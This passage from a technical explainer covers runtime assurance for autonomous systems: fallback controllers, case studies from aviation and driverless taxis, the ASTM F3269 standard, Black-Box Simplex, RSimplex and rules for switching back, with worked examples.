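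The disagreement was material because the engines should idle at one of the reported heights and produce enough thrust to stay in the air at the other. As with the Airbus A310's flaps, the safer response did not depend on which source was faulty. Keeping the thrust on for too long makes a landing longer, whereas cutting it too early can cause a stall. A system that compared the two heights could have blocked the automatic reduction and alerted the crew. Air France 447 shows that an alert alone may not be enough, but on this approach the crew would have had working speed indicators and an aircraft still flying normally.

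### Driverless cars and the minimal risk condition

A driverless taxi has no pilot to take over, so its usual fallback is a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering society, defines this in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces, but need not eliminate, the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car at SAE's Level 3 of automation may rely on a person to take over, but one at Level 4, such as a driverless taxi, has to reach this condition by itself. The standard allows the car to stop in its lane or pull out of traffic, depending on the fault and the surroundings.

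On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misidentified the collision as a side impact.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because it clears the lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or directly in front of it. The taxi had already reached a minimal risk condition by stopping, and it left that condition for one its software treated as better. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

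In this case, no second estimate contradicted the first. The fallback relied on the software's description of the collision, which was wrong. A more cautious rule would let the car move after hitting something only if an independent check showed that the space under and around the car was clear.

Two years later, on 20 December 2025, a power failure in the same city turned off traffic lights over a wide area. Cars operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies took longer, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service during the outage and later announced a software update to give the cars more information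 about power failures.

This fallback depended on a person being free to answer. That works when cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but a power failure affects many cars at once. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer. Like the AESOP drone waiting for its language model, a taxi that relies on shared staff needs a worst-case limit on the delay and a plan for clearing the junction if no answer comes. The taxi's limit has to be based on how busy the staff could be.

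Although one stopped car is a small obstruction, dozens stopped at once can block a road that fire engines need. A safety argument for a single car does not cover this, because it is made by taking the behavior of the rest of the traffic as given.

### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, is the closest thing to an official specification for these systems in aviation. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones, though it may also suit crewed aircraft. It allows a person to be either the guarded function or the fallback, and it uses ground-collision avoidance with a human pilot as an example.

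The standard surrounds an untrusted "complex function" with four trusted parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour, a switch selects whose output the aircraft uses, and one or more recovery functions provide the fallback. The mandatory requirements include the following:

- The recovery function accepts only data that the input manager has checked.
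- Its output is ready at the moment the monitor selects it.
- It keeps the aircraft within limits that the designer has defined in advance.
- The designer accounts for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- If there are several recovery functions, the monitor has a rule for choosing between them.

The designer must also work out the system's coverage, which is

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

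D_RF is the set of operating conditions in which at least one recovery function is shown to keep the aircraft safe, and D_M is the set in which at least one monitor is shown to detect misbehaviour. The aircraft may use the system only in conditions that belong to both sets. For example, if a car's monitor works only in clear weather and its brakes are proven only on dry roads, the coverage is clear weather on dry roads. An icy road on a clear day is outside that coverage, even though the monitor works there.

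Most of the cases above would have raised difficult questions under these rules, which didn't exist in 2009 and don't apply to cars. The input manager must check all data for consistency, and a height of −8 feet is inconsistent with an aircraft still in the air. Waymo's remote staff were not always ready when a car needed them. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was safe only if the software could recognise a person under the car. For Air France 447, the designer would have had to show that an ordinary crew could recover without airspeed readings in conditions likely to freeze the probes.

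The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent frequent switching, and avoid using a fallback to make up for a badly designed complex function. It does not prescribe a specific false-alarm rate, so Auto GCAS's 1.5-second limit could not have come from the standard alone.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by members of the group that revised the standard, that the trusted parts (the monitor, switch and recovery function) need the level of assurance that the guarded function would have needed by itself. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, the trusted parts have to meet the strictest level. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that if engineers put the monitor inside the boundary around the learned function, they can either verify the monitor only as thoroughly as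 the learned function, which defeats the monitor's purpose, or verify the learned function as thoroughly as the monitor, which is expensive and may be impossible.

Whether a recovery is acceptable also depends on where the system operates. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated land. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach people on the ground. Losing the aircraft is acceptable there, but would not be with passengers on board.

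### When to do without runtime assurance

Hobbs and colleagues favour runtime assurance but also explain when engineers should avoid it. It adds cost, complexity and testing, as well as more parts that can fail and more points to attack. They recommend asking two questions before using it.

Engineers don't need a second controller and a switch if a simple controller would meet the requirements, or if they can verify the advanced controller exhaustively. For the car, the question is how much the new estimator would improve the driving. If the old one makes the car brake a few metres early and nobody minds, the safest decision is not to install the new one.

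The other question is whether a failure would endanger people or the mission. A film-recommendation program can be wrong from time to time without endangering either. Runtime assurance is appropriate when failures are serious, only a complex controller can do the job, and engineers can't certify that controller by ordinary means. Even then, Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should supplement some confidence in the advanced controller rather than replace it.

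The accidents also raise the question of whether the fallback is safe in the situations that trigger it. On Air France 447, ice triggered the fallback and also removed the speed readings that pilots normally use. For Waymo, the power failure caused the requests for help and made them all arrive at once.

### What a few cases can show about rates

One accident proves that an assumption can fail, but estimating how often it fails also requires knowing how many times the fallback worked. Investigators write long reports about crashes and manufacturers publicise rescues, but an uneventful return to the old controller may never be made public.

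Suppose a system has fallen back 100 times and crashed once. The observed crash rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. Someone who had read only the accident report would know of one fallback and one crash. In its investigation, BEA also studied other cases in which A330s and similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Estimating how often crews cope requires such cases.

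The Auto GCAS figures have the opposite bias, because a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even if there were none, 12 successes out of 12 would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 78%. The Air Force Research Laboratory states on its page that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Twelve successes in a row would happen 78% of the time if the true rate were 98%, and still 7% of the time if it were 80%. The rescues are convincing evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives, but they are too few to confirm the 98% figure.

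Waymo's 7,000 crossings all took place during one power failure, so for estimating how the fleet handles outages in general, they are closer to one observation than to 7,000. Interpreting them also requires a matching count of the cars that got stuck.

To produce better figures, operators would have to log every fallback, including the unnecessary ones, along with the hours of operation and any dangerous situations in which the system should have acted but didn't. Auto GCAS is required to record part of this, namely data about every activation. Missed cases are harder to collect because they produce no activation to record.

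## What if the baseline is itself unreliable?

The methods so far assume that the baseline works once it takes over. The pilots of Air France 447 and the pull-over manoeuvre of Cruise's taxi were both fallbacks that failed when the system needed them. A baseline can be unreliable for four different reasons:

- It was never correct. For example, a braking program may have a bug that appears only at certain speeds.
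- The plant has changed since engineers verified the baseline, perhaps because the brakes have worn or the load is heavier.
- The surroundings have changed what counts as safe. Someone may have put up a barrier two metres in front of the wall.
- Its measurements are wrong. The program and the brakes work, but the old distance estimate is further off than its error bound allows.

### Checking each plan before relying on it

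A conventional baseline must be able to keep the plant safe starting from any state the advanced controller might put it in. Engineers have no direct method of building such a controller if the plant's equations or limits are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for such a baseline in cyber-physical systems (CPS), meaning machines under software control. Its baseline can be a neural network or an optimisation program, and may even be faulty, because the decision module checks each of the baseline's plans during operation and keeps the last one that passed.

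The system repeats these steps in every decision period:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline adds further commands, making a complete plan that begins with the proposed command and should end somewhere safe.
3. The decision module uses a model of the plant to work out where the whole plan would lead. A simulation is enough if the model predicts the motion exactly. If there are disturbances or measurement errors, the module needs reachability analysis.
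4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
5. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module deletes that command. When only one command is left, the plant repeats it.

Every accepted plan begins with the advanced controller's own command, so the advanced controller stays in charge for as long as the plans pass.

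Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, updates its plan every half second, and the wall ahead is certain to be at least 21 metres away. The advanced controller proposes to hold speed for the next half second, and the baseline adds full braking at 5 m/s² until the car stops. This plan needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres, so the decision module accepts and stores it. Half a second later, the wall may be only 16 metres away. The advanced controller proposes to hold speed again, but a bug now makes the baseline add braking at only 2 m/s². The new plan needs 5 + 25 = 30 metres, so the decision module rejects it and uses the rest of the stored plan, which is full braking. The car stops at least 6 metres from the wall, even though the baseline is still broken. Ordinary Simplex would have handed control to that baseline, which needed 25 metres to stop.

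### The safety and transparency theorems

A plan is permanently safe from a given state if, under every disturbance the model allows, the plant stays within its limits while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever. The car's last command is "brake", which keeps a stopped car where it is. A decision module is correct if it accepts only permanently safe plans, even if it rejects some of them.

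By the safety theorem, if the system starts with a permanently safe plan stored and the decision module is correct, the plant never leaves its limits, whatever the two controllers output.

The proof is by induction over the steps. The first stored plan is permanently safe by assumption. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. The decision module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan, and the plant carries out the first command. By the definition of permanent safety, the plant is still within its limits, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The plant therefore stays within its limits at every step.

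A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the advanced controller would never get to do anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a transparency theorem as well. The advanced controller's command reaches the plant at every step if three conditions hold:

- For each command it proposes, there is a permanently safe plan that begins with that command.
- The baseline always finds such a plan when one exists.
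- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

The proof shows that if a plan exists, the baseline finds one, and the decision module accepts it, then the plan's first command is the advanced controller's. In practice, baselines rarely find a plan every time one exists, and decision modules rarely accept every plan they should. These failures cause unnecessary fallbacks rather than accidents.

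### What still has to be right

Instead of the baseline, engineers have to trust the plant model, the program that checks the plans, and the first stored plan.

An error in the plant model can still cause a crash, as in the earlier wet-road example, where the car could not brake as hard as the model predicted.

Traditional control theory also needs an accurate model, so Mehmood and colleagues argue that this dependence is not overly burdensome. But a traditional baseline keeps measuring and correcting, whereas a stored plan is a fixed list of commands. In their own reachability calculations, uncertainty in speed made the range of possible positions grow with every step because nothing in the plan corrected for it.

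The first plan is usually easy to supply; for example, a parked car can stay parked. Building a controller that is safe from every state the car might later reach is much harder.

### Robots and fighter aircraft

In the first experiment, simulated robots started evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units. Each had to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another robot. Both controllers were optimisation programs, and the researchers could make them unreliable by stopping the optimisation early. The advanced controller steered the robots towards their targets, and the baseline steered them out of the circle.

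At step 11 of a run with seven robots, the baseline produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and followed the plan from the previous step, and no robots collided. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans. All the robots still arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The check could pass unsafe plans. A plan passed if the robots stayed far enough apart while carrying it out and their straight-line paths afterwards never crossed. Two robots moving in the same direction on parallel lines one unit apart would pass, even if the one behind was faster and would overtake the other, violating the 1.7-unit minimum separation. The runs described contained no such failure, but the safety theorem doesn't cover a check that allows one.

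The second experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The baseline came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original look-up table took up hundreds of gigabytes, so earlier researchers had compressed it into neural networks. Mehmood and colleagues had good reasons not to trust this baseline. Nobody had proved the table correct, the compression lost information, and most analysis had covered only two aircraft. The networks' commands also don't allow for the time an F-16 needs to roll before it can turn.

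| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In all three cases, the decision module required aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart, three times the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a test with seven aircraft, the researchers changed the required distance to 1,000 and then 500 feet by editing the check. Changing it in the networks would have required retraining.

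These results show that two unreliable controllers can produce safe flight when the world matches the model. The F-16 checks used a simulation without wind, and the closest approach was only half a foot above the 1,500-foot limit, so the guarantee has almost no allowance for error. The checks for seven robots did include measurement errors and disturbances and took about 2 milliseconds or less, but the robots' equations are much simpler than an aircraft's. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that speed, a single processor could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in each two-second decision period, so longer plans would need faster or parallel computers.

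Rejecting the whole group's plan can also keep the group from making progress. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues therefore let some robots revert to stored commands while others continue with the new plan. When a plan fails the safety check, the decision module replaces one robot's part with its stored commands and checks again, repeating this until a combination passes. In the worst case, every robot reverts, which the previous check has already shown to be safe.

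| Number of robots | Reached target when all revert together | Reached target when only some revert |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The figures are averages over 20 runs of 200 steps. When all the robots reverted together, they often kept moving outwards and trying again until time ran out. The 12-robot run in which every robot arrived was therefore not typical of the later tests.

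### When the plant has changed

Black-Box Simplex needs a correct plant model, and damage can make a correct model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, address this with a monitor that measures how far the plant departs from its model. They write the plant's motion as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f,

where x is the state, u is the command, and f is everything the model leaves out. In a healthy plant f is small. The monitor subtracts the motion that the model predicts from the motion that the sensors measure, and filters out rapid fluctuations. Wang and colleagues prove that the result equals the filtered value of f whatever commands the advanced controller sends. The monitor can therefore detect damage even while the software is also misbehaving.

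For example, on a 5% downhill slope, gravity accelerates the car at about 0.5 m/s². If the car is commanded to hold speed but accelerates at this rate, the monitor reports a discrepancy of 0.5 m/s².

The system reverts to the baseline if this discrepancy exceeds what a healthy plant could produce, or if the state is about to leave the safe region. The baseline then subtracts the measured discrepancy from its usual command. On the slope, it would command 5.5 m/s² of braking to get 5. This works only if the brakes can deliver the extra 0.5 m/s². If they can deliver no more than 5, the car slows at only 4.5.

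The safety proof compares the damaged plant with an ideal one for which f is zero. Engineers compute an ellipsoid that the ideal plant never leaves under the baseline. Wang and colleagues show that, after the switch, the damaged plant stays within a distance ε of the ideal one. Engineers therefore shrink the ellipsoid by ε, and the system switches before the plant leaves the smaller region. The ideal plant then stays inside the smaller region, so the damaged plant stays inside the original one.

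The monitor detected 99.9% of 5,000 simulated failures of an aircraft's pitch control within 0.2 seconds. But the theorem requires known limits on f, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators. Worn brakes are an actuator fault, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The monitor also couldn't detect them while the car holds its speed, because worn brakes have no effect until the car brakes. The car would have to test its brakes before relying on them, just as the air taxi described earlier confirms how hard it can brake.

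Engineers can also reduce how often the system needs an imperfect baseline. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) describes fine-tuning the learned controller on the baseline's interventions. In the paper's experiments, this improved safety and performance even when the baseline used an inexact plant model.

### When the safety limits move

A baseline can also become unsafe even if the plant stays the same. If a person steps into a robot's working area, the robot's usual resting place may now be forbidden. Redesigning the controller for the new limits usually takes too long. In *Emergency-Brake Simplex*, Shen and Wang (2025) keep the controller and move its target instead.

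The method relies on the Lyapunov function, the energy-like number that never rises under the baseline. The states with no more energy than the current one form an ellipsoid centred on the target, and the plant cannot leave it. Moving the target moves the ellipsoid, so the software searches for a target whose ellipsoid fits inside the new limits. It favours the smallest such ellipsoid because that leaves the most room for further changes.

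The cart in the earlier example has the function V = 1.5x² + xv + v², with x measured from the target. It is 0.6 metres to the right of its target and moving back toward it at 0.3 m/s when an obstacle blocks everything to the left of the 0.2-metre mark. The baseline would drive the cart into the obstacle. Suppose the software moves the target to 0.5 metres. The cart is then 0.1 metres from its target, V is 0.075, and the ellipsoid extends √(0.075/1.25) = 0.245 metres to each side. The cart therefore stays between 0.255 and 0.745 metres from the original target, clear of the obstacle.

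If the obstacle extended to 0.45 metres, no target would pass this test, although a controller that braked harder might still save the cart. In Shen and Wang's simulations with a 1.5-second deadline, the method found a solution in 49.44% of cases, while redesigning the controller never met the deadline. The system would still need another emergency response for the remaining cases. The method also assumes that the system knows the new limits, which may come from a learned estimator.

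### Several baselines with one plant model

A system can have more than one baseline. Jäger and colleagues (2026) gave a delivery robot two path-following controllers, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. They calculated in advance the set of states each controller can recover from, for different ranges of path curvature. During operation, the decision module uses only the sets for the curves ahead. The advanced controller may continue if at least one baseline could recover from the predicted state. After a fallback, the slower baseline can hand over to the faster one once the switch is safe.

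The researchers tested this by reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. In 1,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, the robot never strayed more than 0.967 metres from its path, within its limit of 1 metre. With both baselines available, the advanced controller could take the robot an average of 0.44 metres off its path before the system intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each baseline was used alone.

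The real robot behaved differently, straying as far as 11.44 metres when the decision module looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, as the theory allows. The researchers then made the module predict further ahead, so that it intervened earlier.

| Prediction on the real robot | Slower baseline alone | Faster baseline alone | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s ahead | 0 violations in 41 interventions | 0 in 45 | 3 in 43 |
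| 0.75 s ahead | 0 in 25 | 0 in 21 | 0 in 24 |

When predicting half a second ahead, only the system with two baselines broke the limit, and it did so when it switched directly to the faster baseline. Both recoverable sets came from the same simplified equations, which leave out wheel slip and motor delays, so the second baseline offered no protection against this common-mode error in the model. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead worked in every test, but the researchers found that figure by experiment, and their proof does not cover the real robot. They suggest including slip and delays in the analysis.

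### A learned backup with no guarantee

For some machines, nobody can calculate a recoverable set, and the best available backup is a learned controller. The highway-overtaking system of Tabbara and colleagues, for example, switches to a learned backup when a network predicts that the backup would soon have no safety margin left.

The researchers measured the network's overconfidence on 10,000 states, each from a different simulated run. They let the backup take over from each state and compared the margin it kept with the margin the network had predicted. Conformal calibration then gave a correction that has at least a 94% probability of being large enough for a new state.

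This guarantee covers one prediction, not a whole run. It also doesn't make the backup safe. When the corrected margin reaches zero, the system switches to the backup even if the true margin is already negative. The calibration states also came from a system that switched without the correction. With the correction, the system switches at different times, so the car may encounter different states.

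In the version with five networks, the ordinary controller keeps control as long as at least one network predicts a positive margin after correction. This is a further weakness, because the highest of five predictions is likely to be an overestimate. If each corrected prediction is too high in 6% of cases, at least one of the five could be too high in up to 30%. Jäger and colleagues use a similar rule, but each of their baselines has a proof for the modelled robot.

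Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage that tests the finished system. They run it N times from random starting states and count the k runs that fail. They model the probability of a safe run with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose mean is (N − k)/(N + 1). The ensemble failed in 2 of 50 trials, which gives a mean of 94% and, with 95% confidence, a safety rate of at least 88%.

The proof sets its risk level only after counting the failures, which ordinary conformal theory does not allow. But the lower end of the distribution equals the standard exact confidence limit for a proportion, so the 88% figure is valid as long as nobody used the same 50 trials to choose the system's settings.

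This second guarantee covers whole runs, including the effects of switching, but only for starting states drawn the same way as in the tests. It doesn't cover denser traffic, and it can't show whether a particular overtaking manoeuvre is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that 99.9% of runs are safe would take 2,995 runs without a failure.

### When the baseline's own measurement is wrong

RSimplex excludes sensor faults, and Black-Box Simplex begins every check from the measured state, so neither helps if the measured state is wrong. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the wall is 16 metres away. The new estimator correctly gives 16 metres, but the old one gives 24, an error of 8 metres when its error is supposed to be at most 3.

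The decision module subtracts 3 metres from 24 and calculates that the wall is at least 21 metres away. That is more than the 17.35 metres it requires, so it doesn't fall back. Falling back wouldn't help anyway, because the baseline uses the same 24 metres and would not brake fully yet.

Consider three possible rules:

- **Trust the baseline.** The car ignores the new estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that it holds its speed until the old estimate is 13 metres and then brakes fully.
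- **Use the smaller estimate.** Every half second, the car takes the smaller of the two estimates and brakes to a stop if it is below 17.35 metres.
- **Stop on disagreement.** The car brakes to a stop if the estimates differ by more than 3.35 metres, the three-sigma threshold from earlier. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

In the following table, we assume that any error stays constant as the car approaches. Once the car starts an emergency stop, it ignores both distances and brakes until its speedometer reads zero.

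| Old estimate | New estimate | True distance | Trust the baseline | Use the smaller estimate | Stop on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 16 m | 16 m | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | Stops 6 m short | Stops 6 m short |
| 24 m | 16 m | 24 m | Stops 3 m short | Stops 14 m short | Stops 14 m short |
| 60 m | 52 m | 52 m | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | Stops 7 m short | Stops 42 m short |
| 24 m | 24 m | 16 m | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s | Hits the wall at 6.3 m/s | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |

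Using the smaller estimate is the best of the three rules for this car. It avoids the crash when only the old estimate is too high, and unlike stopping on every disagreement, it lets the car continue while the wall is far away. It also needs a weaker assumption than the original switching rule, because the car is in danger only when both estimates are too high at once, as in the last row. The new estimator needs no proven error bound, because under this rule it can only make the car brake earlier.

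Using the smaller of the two distance estimates causes extra braking. If the new estimator reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car stops for it. Even when both estimators are working properly, with independent Gaussian errors and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 metres, the smaller estimate is on average 45 centimetres too low.

### When stopping is also dangerous

The smaller estimate is the more cautious one only because braking is safe at any distance from a wall. More generally, one estimate is more cautious than another if every action that is safe under the first is also safe under the second. Sometimes neither estimate is more cautious than the other in this sense.

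Suppose the car is approaching a level crossing at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and a train will arrive in two seconds. The old estimate puts the tracks 24 metres ahead and the new one puts them 16 metres ahead. The crossing is 6 metres wide, the car is 4 metres long, and full braking takes 19.6 metres.

| True distance to the tracks | If the car brakes fully | If the car holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | Stops 4.4 m before the tracks | Is on the tracks when the train arrives |
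| 16 m | Is on the tracks when the train arrives | Clears the tracks after 1.9 s |

Each estimate makes a different action safe, so neither is "more cautious" than the other. Accelerating at the engine's limit of 2 m/s² doesn't help either, because from 24 metres the car would still need 2.1 seconds to clear the tracks.

At this point the car can only choose the action that is more likely to be right, and either braking or continuing can still put it in front of the train. With the clear-weather error rates used earlier, the new estimator is wrong and the old one right in 91% of disagreements, so braking would be the better choice. In the fog that affects only the old estimator, that figure is 16%, and the car should probably keep going.

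The designer can prevent this dilemma by making the car slow down earlier. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so braking would be safe whether the tracks were 16 or 24 metres away.

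## When should control return to the new estimator?

A fallback leaves the plant with its older controller, which is usually slower or more cautious. A latching fallback stays in force until a person resets it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the original Simplex design latched, disabling the advanced controller after a dangerous command until someone re-enabled it by hand. With the alternative, reverse switching, the decision module returns control to the advanced controller automatically.

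Latching gives people time to find the cause and limits how many chances the alarm has to fail. If Fallback-Safe MPC instead returned control to the new estimator after every alarm, it could face several faults in one run. With ten faults, each with an independent 5% chance of going undetected, it would have a 40% chance of missing at least one.

Requiring a person to reset the alarm lowers performance because the plant stays on the baseline controller for longer. Suppose the alarm goes off by mistake once per hour of advanced control. If a person takes an hour to reset it, the plant spends half its time on the baseline. If control returns automatically after ten seconds, the plant spends only about 0.3% of its time there.

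Whether control should return automatically or stay with the trusted controller until someone resets it (latching) depends mainly on why the system fell back. Auto GCAS can return control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, because the climb has removed the danger that triggered it. If a vehicle brakes because of a cracked lens, the fault is still there after it stops. An automatic return therefore suits fallbacks caused by the plant's position or speed, while latching suits suspected faults in the estimator. Engineers can also combine the two, for example by allowing automatic returns but latching after the third fallback in an hour.

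### Why not return as soon as the alarm clears?

For the car with a half-second decision period, the distance to the wall is known exactly, and the advanced controller always accelerates at 2 m/s². The decision module uses the ordinary switching rule in both directions, so the advanced controller gets control back whenever the rule would allow it to continue.

| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed | Controller for the next half second |
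|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 17.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 17.4 m | Baseline |
| 0.5 s | 12.6 m | 7.5 m/s | 11.2 m | Advanced |
| 1.0 s | 8.6 m | 8.5 m/s | 13.5 m | Baseline |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m | 6.0 m/s | 8.2 m | Baseline |
| 2.0 s | 2.6 m | 3.5 m/s | 4.0 m | Baseline |
| 2.5 s | 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.2 m | Advanced |
| 3.0 s | 0.8 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.2 m | Baseline |

The car never becomes unsafe, but it lurches between full braking and full acceleration, and control changes hands five times in three seconds.

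Noise can have the same effect on an alarm that compares estimates. If the new estimator has a steady error exactly at the alarm threshold, each test has an even chance of setting off the alarm. At ten independent tests a second, control would switch about five times a second.

An alarm can also clear while the danger remains. In the simulated deer crossing described by Antonante and colleagues, the alarm stopped because the radar had stopped detecting the deer too.

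### How two stable controllers can make an unstable system

Kloos and Majumdar showed that rapid switching can also make oscillations grow. The cart from the earlier example, with position x and velocity v, should settle at a target. A soft controller accelerates it by −1.0625x − 0.5v, and a stiff one by −4.0625x − 0.5v. Either controller alone brings the cart to rest at the target.

Suppose the soft controller acts whenever the cart moves away from the target, and the stiff one whenever it moves back. A cart that leaves the target at 1 m/s travels 0.70 metres out and passes the target again at 1.14 m/s, because the stiff controller pulls it back harder than the soft one slowed it. This happens on every swing, so the cart's speed at the target doubles about every 12 seconds.

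To rule this out, engineers can give each controller its own Lyapunov function, or energy-like number. For the cart, these are

V_soft = (v + 0.25x)² + x²
V_stiff = (v + 0.25x)² + 4x².

Each falls at a rate of λ = 0.5 per second under its own controller, so after T seconds it has shrunk by a factor of e^(−0.5T). A switch doesn't move the cart, but it changes which number counts. V_stiff can be up to four times V_soft, so a switch can multiply the number by at most μ = 4. The decay between switches outweighs this jump if μe^(−λT) < 1, which means

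T > ln(μ)/λ = 1.386/0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds.

This minimum time between switches is called the dwell time. In the runaway example, the switches were only 1.3 and 0.8 seconds apart. Della Rossa, Pasquini and Angeli credit Morse (1996) with showing that a long enough dwell time always exists if the controlled system is linear and stable in every mode.

Limiting the average time between switches can also be enough. In *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, Tanwani (2022) defines an average dwell time τ by allowing at most N₀ + L/τ switches in any period of L seconds. With τ = 2.8 seconds and N₀ = 2, the system may switch up to five times in ten seconds, and some of those switches may be close together.

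As with Kloos and Majumdar's supervisor, the required wait has to happen while the baseline is in control, because safety may require a fallback at any time. If each switch could multiply the number by μ, the baseline would need to run for 2 ln(μ)/λ, or 5.5 seconds. For this cart, 2.8 seconds is enough, because switching from stiff to soft never raises the number.

Jäger and colleagues' 2025 rule for the delivery robot includes such a wait. The advanced controller may act only if the predicted next state is recoverable and the dwell time has passed since the last fallback. Here too, the wait guarantees stability only if the advanced controller is stable.

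### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

The decision module needs a stricter condition for returning to the new estimator than for staying with it, because a dwell time can pass without the situation improving. The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

Suppose the car may return to the advanced controller only when it is five metres farther from the wall than the switching rule requires. After the first fallback, the car brakes to a stop seven metres from the wall. The advanced controller can then run for two seconds before the next fallback, instead of half a second.

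The same approach works for residuals. The system could fall back when a residual exceeds three standard deviations, and return only after ten successive residuals below 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors are independent, a healthy estimator meets this condition after 2.4 seconds on average. For an estimator with a steady error of three standard deviations, the chance that any given ten successive residuals all fall below the limit is less than one in 500 billion. The condition is much less reliable if errors persist from one residual to the next, so the ten residuals should then be taken further apart.

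In *ELEVATE* (2026), a four-legged robot with an arm switches controllers only after several conditions have held for a set time. After leaning against a wall to reach something, the robot returns to its walking controller only if its tilt stays at or below 0.20 radians and every joint moves slower than 1 radian per second for 0.3 seconds. Before it leans on the wall, conditions on distance, angle and arm position must hold for one second. If any condition fails, the current controller keeps running.

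### Handing over without a jolt

Even a well-timed return can jolt the plant if the advanced controller's memory is out of date. Many controllers add up past errors so that they can correct a lasting one. Suppose a cruise controller commands an acceleration of

0.5 × (speed error) + I,

where I grows each second by 0.1 times the speed error. The driver has set 15 m/s, but the baseline holds the car at 10 m/s for 20 seconds. The disconnected controller keeps adding up an error that it can't correct, and I reaches 10 m/s². When it regains control, it demands 12.5 m/s², and it goes on accelerating well after the car has reached 15 m/s.

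Bumpless transfer fixes this by resetting I at every step so that the disconnected controller's output matches the command the plant is receiving. The baseline's command is zero while it holds the speed, so I should be −2.5. The command stays at zero at the handover, then starts to rise at 0.5 m/s² per second.

After a fault, engineers can restart the new estimator from the old estimator's estimate, but the two will then agree because one is a copy of the other. Their agreement is not evidence of recovery until the copied value has almost no weight in the new estimate. If the new estimator keeps 90% of its previous estimate at each step, the copied value still has a weight of 35% after ten steps and takes 44 steps to fall below 1%.

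Another option is to move gradually from one controller to the other by blending their commands. Jäger and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that blended commands can cancel each other out and that such a system is hard to prove safe. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the car will hit the post if the two commands are blended equally. Any smoothing should apply only to the return, since a car that needs full braking during a fallback needs it immediately.

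### Neural Simplex: retraining before the return

If the advanced controller has not changed, it may repeat its mistake when it regains control. Neural Simplex tries to prevent this by retraining a neural controller while the baseline is in control.

The network runs in shadow mode, outputting commands that don't reach the plant. At each step, a simulator predicts what the command would have done, and a reinforcement-learning program updates the network. Commands that would have made the plant unrecoverable, including the one that triggered the fallback, receive a large penalty. For a simulated rover, the penalty was 20,000 points, while reaching the target earned 10,000.

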